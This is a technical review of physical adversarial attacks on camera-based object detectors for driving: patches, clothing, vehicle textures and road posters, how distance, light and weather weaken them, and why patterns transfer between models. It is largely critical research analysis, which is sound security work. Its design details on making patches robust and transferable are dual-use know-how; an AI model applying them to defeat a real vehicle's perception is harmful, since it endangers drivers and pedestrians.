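The two stronger attacks roughly halved detection at 0.5 m and had no visible effect at 1.5 m. YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 m, but a pattern that still worked should have lowered that rate further.

Greater distance did not always weaken the attack. With patterns designed against a road-sign classifier, the one-step attack reduced recognition from 67% to 47% at 0.5 m, and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 m. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the coarser patterns, which remain visible from further away. Each pattern seems to have a distance at which it works best.

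Each of these patterns had been designed for a single view. OpenAI responded five days later, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) conceded that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Enlarging an altered picture of a cat by 0.2%, less than one pixel across a 300-pixel image, restored the correct label. But when the researchers optimised the alteration over many scales and viewpoints, a printed kitten picture kept fooling the classifier as the view changed.

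Lu and colleagues showed that single-view patterns fail against a detector on a moving car. OpenAI replied by showing that a multi-view pattern can keep fooling a classifier, but its test involved no detector, road or vehicle. In October the Illinois group argued in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that a pattern would also have to keep working when the detector's own bounding boxes shifted, and that there was no evidence such patterns existed. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) added that existing 3D adversarial objects had worked from different angles, but only at a roughly fixed distance.

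The stop signs of 2018 provided the missing evidence for detectors, but their patterns were conspicuous. *ShapeShifter* acknowledges that a person would probably notice its signs, though the signs would still read "stop". OpenAI's reply also didn't test the majority vote across frames. To defeat that vote, a pattern would have to fool the model in most frames as the camera approaches, including distant ones where the pattern covers few pixels.

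### Clothing and whole vehicles

A shirt is harder to simulate than a sign because its parts move in different ways. *VFACamou* (2026) names this non-rigid movement as a main reason why pedestrian detectors are harder to attack. Besides rendering the moving body, designers can model how the cloth deforms or repeat a texture over the whole garment so that some of it always shows.

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared such designs under matched conditions in the CARLA driving simulator. It tested 23 attacks against 48 detectors while varying the weather, distance and viewing angle. Its "attack success rate" is the relative loss of recall, so a fall in recall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%. The median across the detectors was 3% for an adversarial T-shirt designed from 40 videos. The best clothing design, a texture called AdvTexture, reached 7%, and two other designs scored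 zero.

On one detector, AdvTexture reduced the detection score from 87 to 74 when it covered the person's entire surface, but only to 81 when it covered part of it. These low figures reflect changes of model as well as view, since most of the 48 detectors were not used to design the attacks. Patches do better under narrower conditions. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports consistently high success head-on and acceptable success at 30 degrees to either side, based on 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle.

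In *PADetBench*, vehicle textures reduced average recall by up to 50%, compared with less than 20% for attacks on pedestrian detection. Lian and colleagues attribute the difference partly to vehicle designs that account for 3D shape. A full-body texture also covers more of the object. Faster R-CNN's mAP for cars was 77.2% without a texture, 37.5% with a random one and 14.1% with ACTIVE, one of the strongest designs, so random colours alone produced nearly two-thirds of ACTIVE's effect.

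### A pattern on the road

A pattern lying on the road shrinks faster with distance than an upright one, because the camera sees it at a shallower and shallower angle. For a camera at height $h$, a marking of length $L$ whose near edge is at distance $Z$ covers

$fh\left(\frac{1}{Z} - \frac{1}{Z+L}\right)$

rows of pixels. With the same focal length and a camera 1.5 m above the road, a 3 m lane marking covers about 42 rows at 10 m and 5 at 30 m. Its width falls to a third over that distance, but its length in the image falls to about an eighth.

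*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes AdvRoad, an appearing attack on camera-based 3D detectors, which estimate the positions of objects around the car from images alone. The attack uses a printed poster that resembles the road surface and is meant to make the detector report a vehicle that isn't there.

The researchers first train an image generator to make posters. A second network, trained on more than 2,000 pictures of real road, penalises posters that don't look like road, while the detector's own loss rewards posters that it detects as a vehicle. The software renders each poster into driving scenes at varied positions, as in EOT. The researchers then fix the generator and adjust its input to find a poster that works well in one particular scene. Against one detector, the first stage alone achieved 23.4% and the two stages together achieved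 62.6%.

Each trial inserts one poster into one image, and succeeds if the detector reports an object within 2 m of the poster's centre. Over 2,000 trials on each of six detectors, AdvRoad's success rate ranged from 37.3% to 62.6%, compared with 1.4% to 8.0% for random patterns. Flat photographs of real vehicles did surprisingly well, reaching 45.1% on their best detector, where AdvRoad reached 49.1%. With a limit of 0.5 m instead of 2 m, AdvRoad's success rate fell to between 8.2% and 28.8%.

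Looking like a road also makes a poster less effective. An earlier poster by some of the same researchers, which could use any pattern, reached 91% on the same detector, compared with 62.6% for AdvRoad.

On a second set of driving images, AdvRoad worked best at 9 to 10 m. At closer range, part of the poster may fall outside the frame, and farther away it covers too few pixels. Wang and colleagues then printed a poster and tested it on a detector they had trained for their own camera.

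| Condition | Detections of a false vehicle | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunlit | 170 of 344 | 49.4% |
| Partly covered | 92 of 210 | 43.8% |
| Wrinkled | 103 of 256 | 40.2% |
| In shade | 78 of 276 | 28.3% |
| Indoors | 57 of 292 | 19.5% |

The trials appear to be video frames, and many probably come from the same videos and so are not independent. The results also included no plain poster for comparison. Still, shade weakened the attack far more than wrinkles did, even though the designers had randomly varied brightness and contrast during training.

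### Light, weather and wear

A simple model of lighting explains much of the loss. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) represents a patch $P$ in a real scene as $\alpha P + \beta$, where $\alpha$ sets the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. If $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.1, black and white areas at 0 and 1 become 0.1 and 0.5, so the pattern reaches the detector with the same shape but only 40% of its contrast.

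*REAP* applies this model to 14,651 real signs in street photographs, placing the patch in perspective and matching the light on each sign. It checks the rendering against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs with and without a printed patch. It also compares the results with those of a simpler, common test that pastes a standard drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds. Each trial uses one sign that the detector found without the patch, and the attack succeeds if the detector misses or mislabels the sign once the patch is added.

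| Detector | Small patch, simple test | Small patch, realistic test | Large patch, simple test | Large patch, realistic test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

Realistic conditions roughly halved the success of small patches, but large ones lost much less. Hingun and colleagues attribute the high success rates in early stop-sign studies to the use of patches close to the largest size. Lighting mattered more than perspective. Without the lighting adjustment, the success rate would have been 23 percentage points higher on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN.

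Designing patches for varied light or weather doesn't reliably make them work better. When Hingun and colleagues added random colour changes and noise to the design process, success hardly changed. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) found that simulated weather did not necessarily help either. It suggests that haze and rain can partly mask the patch during optimisation, and that different weather conditions lead to conflicting changes in the design. The same study found that patches beside vehicles worked best digitally, while patches on the vehicles generally worked better once printed, so digital tests may not identify the best design for physical use.

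Brighter light can strengthen or weaken an attack. AdvRoad worked best in sunlight, but the 2025 study of patch defences found that attacks weakened as the light increased. *AdvSerial* (2026), which tested clothing-type attacks under raised cameras, found no significant difference between indoor and outdoor scenes and averaged the two. Its indoor and outdoor cameras were at different heights, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of light. Brightness itself probably matters less than how closely the scene's lighting matches the lighting used in the design and how the camera sets its exposure.

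Motion blur is worst at close range. During an exposure of length $t$, a sign at distance $Z$ ahead and $X$ to the side of a car moving at speed $v$ shifts by about $fXvt/Z^2$ pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a speed of 15 m/s, a sign 3 m to the side and an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the shift is 5.4 pixels at 10 m and 0.6 at 30 m. The blur would erase fine detail when the patch covers the most pixels. Exposures in daylight are usually much shorter, so this is mainly a problem at dusk and at night.

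Fading permanently reduces a print's contrast, and inks that fade at different rates also shift its colours. Neither *REAP* nor *PADetBench* tests ageing prints, and results from a wrinkled poster are weak evidence of how one would perform after months in the sun.

### From ideal to varied conditions

*PADetBench* gives the clearest comparison of easy and varied conditions. Lian and colleagues first reproduced published results for ACTIVE, the vehicle texture, without rain, snow, fog, night or distant views, and their full test included all of these. The scores below are detection scores in percent, so lower ones mean a stronger attack.

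| Detector and conditions | No texture | Random texture | ACTIVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv7, easy | 93 | 85 | 41 |
| YOLOv7, full range | 90.6 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| PVT, easy | 89 | 78 | 51 |
| PVT, full range | 82.8 | 71.9 | 35.5 |

Against YOLOv7, ACTIVE's advantage over a random texture fell from 44 points in easy conditions to about 1 point over the full range of conditions. But against PVT, a detector with a different kind of network, its advantage grew from 27 points to 36. Harsh conditions can weaken the detector as well as the pattern, and the balance between these effects depends on the model.

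Adversarial stop signs lost nearly all their effect when tested across a range of simulated distances. Faster R-CNN's recall was 89.1% for clean signs, 86.3% for RP2 signs and 86.1% for *ShapeShifter* signs. The choice of detector may also have weakened the effect, because neither pattern was designed on this version of Faster R-CNN.

Simulated streets differ from real ones, and *REAP* can't move the camera around its photographed signs. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) combines the two approaches. It reconstructs a real place from photographs using 3D Gaussian splatting, attaches a patch to an object in the reconstruction and renders the scene from new positions. The patch's *operational envelope* is the range of viewing conditions in which it works.

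Patterns designed without EOT hardly worked outside the original view. Training with changes of position, size and perspective produced most of the improvement, while training with only blur and noise barely helped. Making the simulated changes very large didn't consistently improve results further. Penalties for unprintable colours and rough patterns made little difference, but these comparisons used rendered patches that were never printed, so they couldn't measure the main benefit of printable colours. In 28 driving scenes, the range of views in which the patterns worked was also lopsided, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only.

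### What an average can hide

Yuan and Zhang also attached printed patches to seven real objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each scene on average. The patches were supposed to make a classifier give a chosen wrong label. They succeeded in 45.3% of photographs overall, but the rate varied enormously:

| Distance | Less than 15 degrees off-axis | 15 to 45 degrees | More than 45 degrees |
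| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | not reported |

The 66.9% at a steep angle is hard to explain by geometry alone. The seven objects may not be evenly spread across the cells.

Averages can also make a simulation look more accurate than it is. Pasting a flat patch into the image predicted 51.7% success overall, only 6 points too high, but it predicted 59.9% for the close, steep views in which the real patch almost never worked. *AdvScene* predicted 46.0% overall, which Yuan and Zhang describe as 99.3% consistency, but its errors at different distances and angles had largely cancelled out. For head-on views beyond 3 m, it predicted 42.2% when the real rate was 24.7%.

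An average success rate over frames from a moving car can hide how a pattern's effect varies with distance. Suppose a car approaches a sign at constant speed from 60 m to 10 m and records two frames per metre, 100 in all. Pattern A hides the sign in 95% of frames within 40 m but only 5% beyond, so it succeeds in 57 + 2 = 59 frames. Pattern B hides the sign in 59% of frames at every distance. Both have a success rate of 59%, but with pattern A the detector reports the sign in 38 of the first 40 frames. If the car slows down as it approaches, a larger share of its frames come from short range, so pattern A's success rate rises even though the pattern is the same.

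Each distance band also needs its own clean baseline. If a detector misses a distant sign in 70% of frames without a patch and 75% with one, the patch accounts for 5 percentage points, which Yuan and Zhang call the *attack gain*. The baseline can vary a lot. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025) found that, without any adversarial pattern, ambient light and a person's distance, angle and height relative to the camera changed a pedestrian detector's confidence enough to create blind spots in an ordinary street scene.

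## Why does a pattern made for one model fool another?

An attacker who can't inspect the target model has to design the pattern on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. Most of the evidence so far comes from the easier white-box case, where the attacker can inspect the target. Nine of the 16 representative attacks on traffic-sign recognition and vehicle detection in the survey by Wei and colleagues assume this access. Still, some patterns transfer. The stop-sign stickers that Eykholt and colleagues designed on YOLO v2, for example, also worked on Faster R-CNN, though less often.

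It isn't obvious why a pattern made for one detector can fool another with a different structure and parameters. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that researchers don't even agree on why adversarial examples exist. According to all the leading explanations, separately trained models have something in common, but the explanations differ on what it is.

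### Shared features that people don't notice

Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns no person would notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built a theory of transfer on this. They call any number computed from an image a *feature*. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it correlates with the label:

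$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$

It is also robust if the correlation stays positive when an adversary makes the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every image:

$\mathbb{E}[\,\min_\delta\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,] > 0$

A *non-robust feature* is useful, but a small change to the image can reverse what it indicates. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses one of them misleads both.

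To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues faintly altered each training photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, so that a classifier gave it a particular wrong label. They then relabelled the photograph with that wrong class. To a person, every picture in the new training set looks mislabelled. A new classifier trained on this set still got 43.7% of unaltered test photographs right, when guessing would give 10%. Learning from what a person can see in the training pictures would have led to wrong answers, so the classifier must have learned from the faint alterations.

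Ilyas and colleagues tested the link to transfer by training five network designs on mislabelled pictures made with a standard network called ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs are a small sample, but work by Nakkiran, which they cite, supports the same conclusion. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer, and found that a new classifier learned nothing useful from them. Transfer therefore seems to depend on shared features, although adversarial examples can exist without them.

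Gorton and Lewis propose a different mechanism based on *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions. The overlaps cause interference, which is normally small, but an attacker can make it add up. If 50 unrelated features each overlap the target feature by 0.1, and the attacker shifts each of them by 0.1, the target feature shifts by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

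In small artificial networks, more superposition (overlap between the features a network represents) made a network easier to fool, and training it to resist attacks reduced the superposition. Gorton and Lewis could confirm only the second effect in a real image classifier. They think superposition can explain transfer too, but their experiments measured only robustness. For an attack to transfer this way, the features would presumably have to overlap similarly in both networks.

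Both theories deal with faint changes, but an adversarial patch can be as conspicuous as the designer likes. It may also transfer simply because it looks like an object that other models recognise. For example, the patch by Thys and colleagues that resembled a teddy bear might well work on any detector that recognises teddy bears.

### What the angle between two gradients predicts

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much of an attack should survive a change of model. Let $\ell$ be the target's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is, and $\hat\ell$ the surrogate's. For a small change $\delta$ to the image $x$, the target's loss changes almost linearly:

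$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla\ell(x)$

The attacker may change the image by a total distance of at most $\varepsilon$ but knows only the surrogate's gradient. The best available step is to go the full distance along it:

$\hat\delta = \varepsilon\,\nabla\hat\ell \,/\, \|\nabla\hat\ell\|$

Putting this step into the first formula gives the rise in the target's loss:

$\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat\ell \cdot \nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat\ell\|} = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|\cos\theta$

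where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would step along the target's own gradient and raise the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell\|$. The transferred step therefore achieves the white-box amount times the cosine of the angle.

Suppose the target's gradient has length 2, its cosine with the surrogate's gradient is 0.2, and the step has length 0.5. The white-box attack raises the target's loss by 1.0, and the transferred attack raises it by 0.2. Under the linear formula, the transferred attack could match the white-box increase with a step five times as long.

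A cosine of 0.2 is far above chance. The cosine between two random directions in a space of $n$ pixel values typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A colour patch of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 values, so the chance level is about 0.002, a hundredth of the cosine in the example.

The linear estimate is less reliable for longer steps because the loss can curve. In the example, the linear gain is $0.4\varepsilon$. If the target's loss bends downwards along the step and adds a term of $-0.1\varepsilon^2$, the total gain at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is 0.175, close to the predicted 0.2. At $\varepsilon = 4$ the two terms cancel, and at $\varepsilon = 5$ the attack lowers the target's loss, which improves its answer. Demontis and colleagues note that the approximation can hold for larger changes if the model is nearly linear.

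A patch replaces every pixel it covers, which is about as large a change as possible. The designer optimizes the patch in many small steps, and the gradients of both models change along the way. In a detector, the highest-scoring box may change too. The cosine between the two models' gradients on a clean image therefore helps compare surrogates, but it can't predict the success rate of a finished patch.

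Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers for handwritten digits and Android malware, but not on object detectors. When the gradients were better aligned, the attack designed on the surrogate was more similar to the one designed on the target, and its effect was closer to that of a white-box attack.

### How many directions two models share

The gradient is the most effective direction for an attack, but other directions work too. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved that at most $1/\alpha^2$ (rounded down) mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient. If a fifth of the gradient's effect is enough to change the label, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and there can be up to 25 such directions. The more of these directions each model has, the more likely two models are to share some.

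They counted these directions for networks that read handwritten digits. They also tested random mixtures of the directions that worked.

| Type of network | Directions that fool the first network | Of these, directions that fool the second | Mixtures that fool the first | Mixtures that fool the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 | 80% | 63% |

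Most detectors in this field are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. The convolutional networks had far fewer directions in common, so the result for fully connected networks probably overstates how many directions detectors share.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image of a digit must change before a network labels it differently. In the adversarial direction, the first network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. A change slightly larger than the minimum therefore usually crosses both. Training the second network on adversarial examples widened the gap between the boundaries to 0.63, but the second boundary was still well within the attack's step of 5.

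Some attacks transfer without using any model. Tramèr and colleagues used the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7 to shift each digit towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, and from 99.3% to 43% for a small neural network. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 99.9% to 76%.

But two vulnerable models don't always share a weakness. In another test, Tramèr and colleagues gave two pixels at the centre of each image opposite signs for a 3 and matching signs for a 7. A linear model can't use this clue, because it depends on the product of two pixels, but a quadratic model can rely on it completely. Before the change, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two models. Afterwards, each model was still easy to fool, but attacks made for one didn't work on the other. This fits Ilyas and colleagues'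 account, in which transfer depends on what the models have learned to use.

### Why smoother surrogates work better

Transfer also depends on the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues compared models of the same type trained with strong and weak *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps the learned function smooth. The smoother models were harder to fool, but attacks made on them transferred better. A very irregular loss has many small peaks that depend on the training examples, and an attack that settles on one of them may fail even on the same type of model trained on different data. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data produced attacks that transferred about as well as those from surrogates trained on all of it.

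*Adversarial training*, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, has a similar effect. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained classifiers rely on broader and more meaningful parts of the image, and that attacks designed on them transfer better. Publishing an adversarially trained model therefore also gives attackers a better surrogate for designing attacks on other models.

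It is less clear whether an attack transfers better from a "flat" optimum, where small changes to the pattern hardly weaken it. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves a bound that favours flat optima if the surrogates are similar enough to the target, but an attacker can't check that condition when the target is unknown. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that experiments on flatness have given conflicting results.

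### Designing a patch to transfer

A patch can overfit to its surrogate, much as a model can overfit to its training data. The most direct remedy is to optimise one patch against an *ensemble* of several surrogates.

The cosine formula gives an idea of the benefit. Suppose that $n$ surrogates have gradients of equal length, and that every pair of models, including the target, has a cosine of $c$. The cosine between the surrogates' average gradient and the target's is then:

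$c \,/\, \sqrt{(1 + (n-1)c)/n}$

With $c = 0.2$, one surrogate gives 0.2, two give 0.26 and five give 0.33. Adding more raises this to at most $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45. The first few surrogates help most, and no ensemble of this kind reaches white-box strength.

Real surrogates can also pull the pattern in opposite directions. If two gradients of equal length have a cosine of −0.8, their average is 32% as long as either one, so each surrogate gets a much weaker attack than it would alone. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* measures the cosines between candidate surrogates before choosing among them, because surrogates that are too similar add little and ones that are too different conflict. In the paper's tests, an earlier ensemble method given very different surrogates transferred worse than a method that used only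 one. The paper's own method rotates conflicting gradients until they no longer oppose each other, whereas older methods discarded the conflicting parts.

The same work combines two kinds of objective. The first lowers the detector's final score, which is efficient but relies on last layers that are specific to each model. The second disturbs *intermediate features*, the patterns of activity inside the network, which different models are more likely to share. Disturbing these features alone may not make the detector miss anything, so including the score objective keeps the search directed at a missed detection.

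*AdvSerial* also attacks features, by weakening the signs of a person across the whole body instead of using one striking pattern to distract the detector. It cites earlier evidence that smooth patterns transfer better than fine detail. If so, the smoothness that helps a printed pattern remain effective when seen through a camera may also help it fool other models.

### T-SEA: one surrogate, varied in three ways

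Good surrogate models for an ensemble can be hard to find. *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tries to get the same benefit from a single detector by adding random variation during the patch's design. It slightly crops, rotates and recolours the photographs. It also randomly rescales the output of some of the detector's layers, so the patch is optimised against a slightly different network at each step. It blanks out a random square of the patch as well, which stops the effect from depending on one small area.

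They started from the patch by Thys and colleagues, which later papers call AdvPatch, and designed their own patch on YOLO v2. The table gives mAP for finding people, scaled so that each detector's score without a patch is 100.

| Patch | YOLO v2 (surrogate) | Average of seven other detectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain grey | 67.8 | 75.0 |
| AdvPatch | 5.7 | 36.5 |
| AdvPatch with better training settings | 3.6 | 16.6 |
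| T-SEA | 1.7 | 9.2 |

The grey patch lowered the other detectors' scores by 25 points just by covering part of each person. AdvPatch lowered them by another 38.5 points. Better training settings, mainly a steadier step size and a smaller patch during the design, added another 20 points to the drop, and the three kinds of variation that give T-SEA its name added only 7 more.

Huang and colleagues also tested each kind of variation separately, with YOLO v5 as the surrogate. The other detectors' average fell from 48.3 to 42.4 with varied photographs, 39.4 with varied layers, 32.5 with masking and 19.6 with all three. Varying the photographs made the patch weaker on YOLO v5 itself, as one would expect from a remedy for overfitting. But the starting figures are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for the original AdvPatch, so the improved settings may account for some of the combined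 gain.

The choice of surrogate made more difference than any of these techniques. T-SEA patches designed on YOLO v2 left the other detectors with an average score of 9.2, while those designed on a small version of YOLO v3 left them with 47.9. Transfer between two models could also be stronger in one direction than the other. A patch designed on YOLO v2 reduced YOLO v3 to 4.5, but one designed on YOLO v3 only reduced YOLO v2 to 31.0. The angle between two models' gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate, so alignment alone can't explain this difference. The smoothness of the surrogate and the sensitivity of the target probably matter too.

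A patch can also overfit to the photographs used to design it. Against a T-SEA patch designed on YOLO v5, that detector scored 1.4 on photographs like those used in the design, but 37.3 on pictures of people from COCO, a large and more varied collection. The other detectors averaged 38.9 on the COCO pictures, so designing the patch on the target detector hardly helped there. T-SEA's only physical test was a demonstration with the patch on a tablet screen.

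### AdvAD: two surrogates and one unseen detector

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvAD, a patch designed on a true ensemble of two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The method adjusts each detector's weight during the search so that the one with the larger loss doesn't dominate. It also masks parts of the patch, as T-SEA does. The table gives mAP on COCO photographs.

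| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain grey | 58.9 | 47.0 | 56.9 | 54.2 |
| Plain white | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 | 50.5 |
| AdvPatch | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 | 32.1 |
| T-SEA | 28.2 | 34.4 | 40.1 | 34.2 |
| AdvAD | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 | 28.3 |

The average mAP was 54.2 with a grey patch and 28.3 with AdvAD, but these averages overstate transfer because AdvAD's designers had access to two of the three detectors. On SSD, the only unseen detector, mAP was 56.9 with the grey patch, 37.5 with AdvPatch and 32.1 with AdvAD. AdvAD does transfer, but it beats AdvPatch, which dates from 2019, by only 5.4 points. On PASCAL VOC, another set of photographs, its lead on SSD was 2.5 points.

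The comparison is also uneven because Zhu and colleagues designed the AdvPatch and T-SEA patches on a version of YOLOv5 alone, so Faster R-CNN was unseen for those two but not for AdvAD. A fairer test leaves out each detector in turn, and their comparison of different ensembles includes the figures for this.

| Surrogates | Unseen detector | mAP with plain grey patch | mAP with designed patch | Difference |
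| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | YOLOv5 | 58.9 | 28.2 | 30.7 |
| YOLOv5 and SSD | Faster R-CNN | 47.0 | 33.9 | 13.1 |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | SSD | 56.9 | 32.1 | 24.8 |

The benefit of the design varies by more than a factor of two, depending on which detector is unseen. Oddly, YOLOv5 did worse against the patch designed without it (28.2 mAP) than against the one designed on YOLOv5 and SSD (33.1 mAP). Conflicting gradients may explain this, since adding a detector to the ensemble doesn't guarantee a stronger attack on it.

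AdvAD's individual components did little for transfer. Removing the adaptive weighting raised SSD's mAP by only 0.1 points, and removing the masking raised it by 1.0. Removing either the penalty for rough patterns or the object-class term in the objective made the patch slightly more effective against SSD, although both terms helped a good deal against Faster R-CNN, one of the surrogates. Most of AdvAD's advantage on SSD therefore probably comes from using two surrogates, not from how it combines them.

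Zhu and colleagues write that AdvAD achieves high success rates in the physical world, but they show only example images of printed patches and give no rates. They also give only examples from their tests in the CARLA driving simulator. All their numerical evidence for transfer comes from digital tests.

### What a transfer test has to control for

Comparison with a plain patch is essential, and the plain patch's colour matters. A white patch lowered SSD's mAP by 4.8 points more than a grey one, so measuring AdvAD against white instead of grey reduces the benefit of its design from 24.8 points to 20.0. The safest comparison is with the plain patch that lowers mAP the most. The table of AdvAD's results has no row for photographs without a patch, so it doesn't show how much the plain patches themselves lowered mAP.

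Rankings can also change from one laboratory to another. Huang and colleagues found that T-SEA transferred far better than AdvPatch, but Zhu and colleagues found that it did slightly worse on every detector they tested. Zhu and colleagues averaged over all kinds of objects, not just people, which may explain part of the reversal.

"Transfer rate" has more than one meaning. Tramèr and colleagues calculate it only over images that both models classified correctly before the attack and that fooled the surrogate afterward. Suppose both models classify the same 900 images correctly, the attack fools the surrogate on 450 of them, and 270 of those also fool the target. The transfer rate is 60%, but the attack may have fooled the target on as few as 30% of the 900 images.

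A detector described as "unseen" may still be closely related to the surrogate. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports excellent transfer among YOLO models and attributes it to design features they share. It also reports strong transfer between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN, but both are convolutional.

Many models built for different tasks use the same *backbone*, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) attacked a Faster R-CNN detector and tested the altered images on Mask R-CNN, which outlines objects instead of boxing them. When both models used the same type of backbone, Mask R-CNN's mAP fell from 19.8 to 1.5. An attacker who guesses the backbone correctly may need to know little else, but perhaps nobody outside the company knows which backbone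 a car on sale uses.

### Transformers and large pretrained models

A *transformer* splits the image into small tiles and learns which tiles to combine, even when they are far apart. It may therefore learn different features than a convolutional network does, which makes it a harder test of transfer. All eight detectors in the T-SEA tests were convolutional, and T-SEA's method of varying the layers can't be applied directly to transformers.

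*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) tested whether images altered to fool one detector also fooled others, using YOLOv8, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and a detector based on the Swin transformer. Attacks designed on other models worked best against a small YOLOv8, where mAP fell from 33.3 to 2.9, a loss of 91%. They worked least well against a small Swin model, but its mAP still fell from 32.5 to 8.6, a loss of 74%. Changing the architecture gave a little protection. The attack altered digital images directly, so a printed patch may not transfer as well.

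Transformers aren't always harder to fool. In the full-range tests by Lian and colleagues, the vehicle texture ACTIVE had a large advantage over random colours against PVT, which has a transformer backbone, but almost none against YOLOv7.

Many newer systems start from a large backbone that someone else has trained on a huge number of images, such as CLIP, which matches images with text and also processes images for many vision-language models. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked programs that use such backbones to tell AI-generated images from real ones. Attacks transferred between the CLIP and Swin programs on about 56% of images. The program using DINOv2, a backbone trained on images without labels, strongly resisted attacks designed on the other two. Attacks designed on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP program on 31% of images and the Swin program on 28%.

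All three are transformers, so that alone can't explain DINOv2's resistance. How a backbone was trained seems to matter too, as the theory of shared features predicts. But recognising a generated image may depend on faint traces that a detector of cars or people would ignore, and the attack changed the image files directly. These rates therefore can't be assumed to hold for a printed patch on the road.

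## Does the effect carry from one camera to another?

Tests of transfer between models usually give every model the same images. On a real road, the cameras differ too, and their images of the same printed pattern can differ enough to determine whether an attack works. Some systems add a thermal camera, which barely detects printed colour, or a second ordinary camera to measure distance.

### What differs between two ordinary cameras

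The lens determines how large the pattern appears and how much fine detail survives. Sensor resolution matters less, because many detectors shrink every image to a fixed width. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels takes images 1,920 pixels wide. A patch 0.25 m wide at a distance of 10 m spans 30 pixels, or 10 after the detector shrinks the image to 640 pixels. With twice as many pixels across the sensor and the same lens, the patch spans 60 pixels in the original image but still 10 in the shrunken one. With a wide-angle lens of half the focal length, it spans 5 pixels after shrinking.

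Each pixel on the sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter, and its reading is

$r = \int E(\lambda)\,R(\lambda)\,S(\lambda)\,d\lambda$

where $E$ is the light falling on the print at wavelength $\lambda$, $R$ is the share the ink reflects, and $S$ is the sensitivity of the filtered pixel. Filters vary between sensors. Suppose an ink reflects 80% of the longer red wavelengths and 20% of the shorter ones. A red filter that weights the two equally gives a reading of 0.50, while one that puts 90% of its weight on the longer wavelengths gives 0.74. A colour that is right for one camera may therefore be wrong for another.

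Exposure can remove contrast, since every area bright enough to saturate the sensor comes out white. Many cameras also have a *rolling shutter*, which reads the rows of pixels one after another, so moving objects look slanted. The slant is tiny for road signs. If a sensor takes 20 milliseconds to read 1,000 rows, it reads a sign 90 pixels tall in 1.8 milliseconds. In the earlier motion-blur example, a sign 10 m ahead of a car moving at 15 m/s would shift sideways by about 1 pixel in that time. A flickering projector is a bigger problem, because different rows can record different moments of the flicker.

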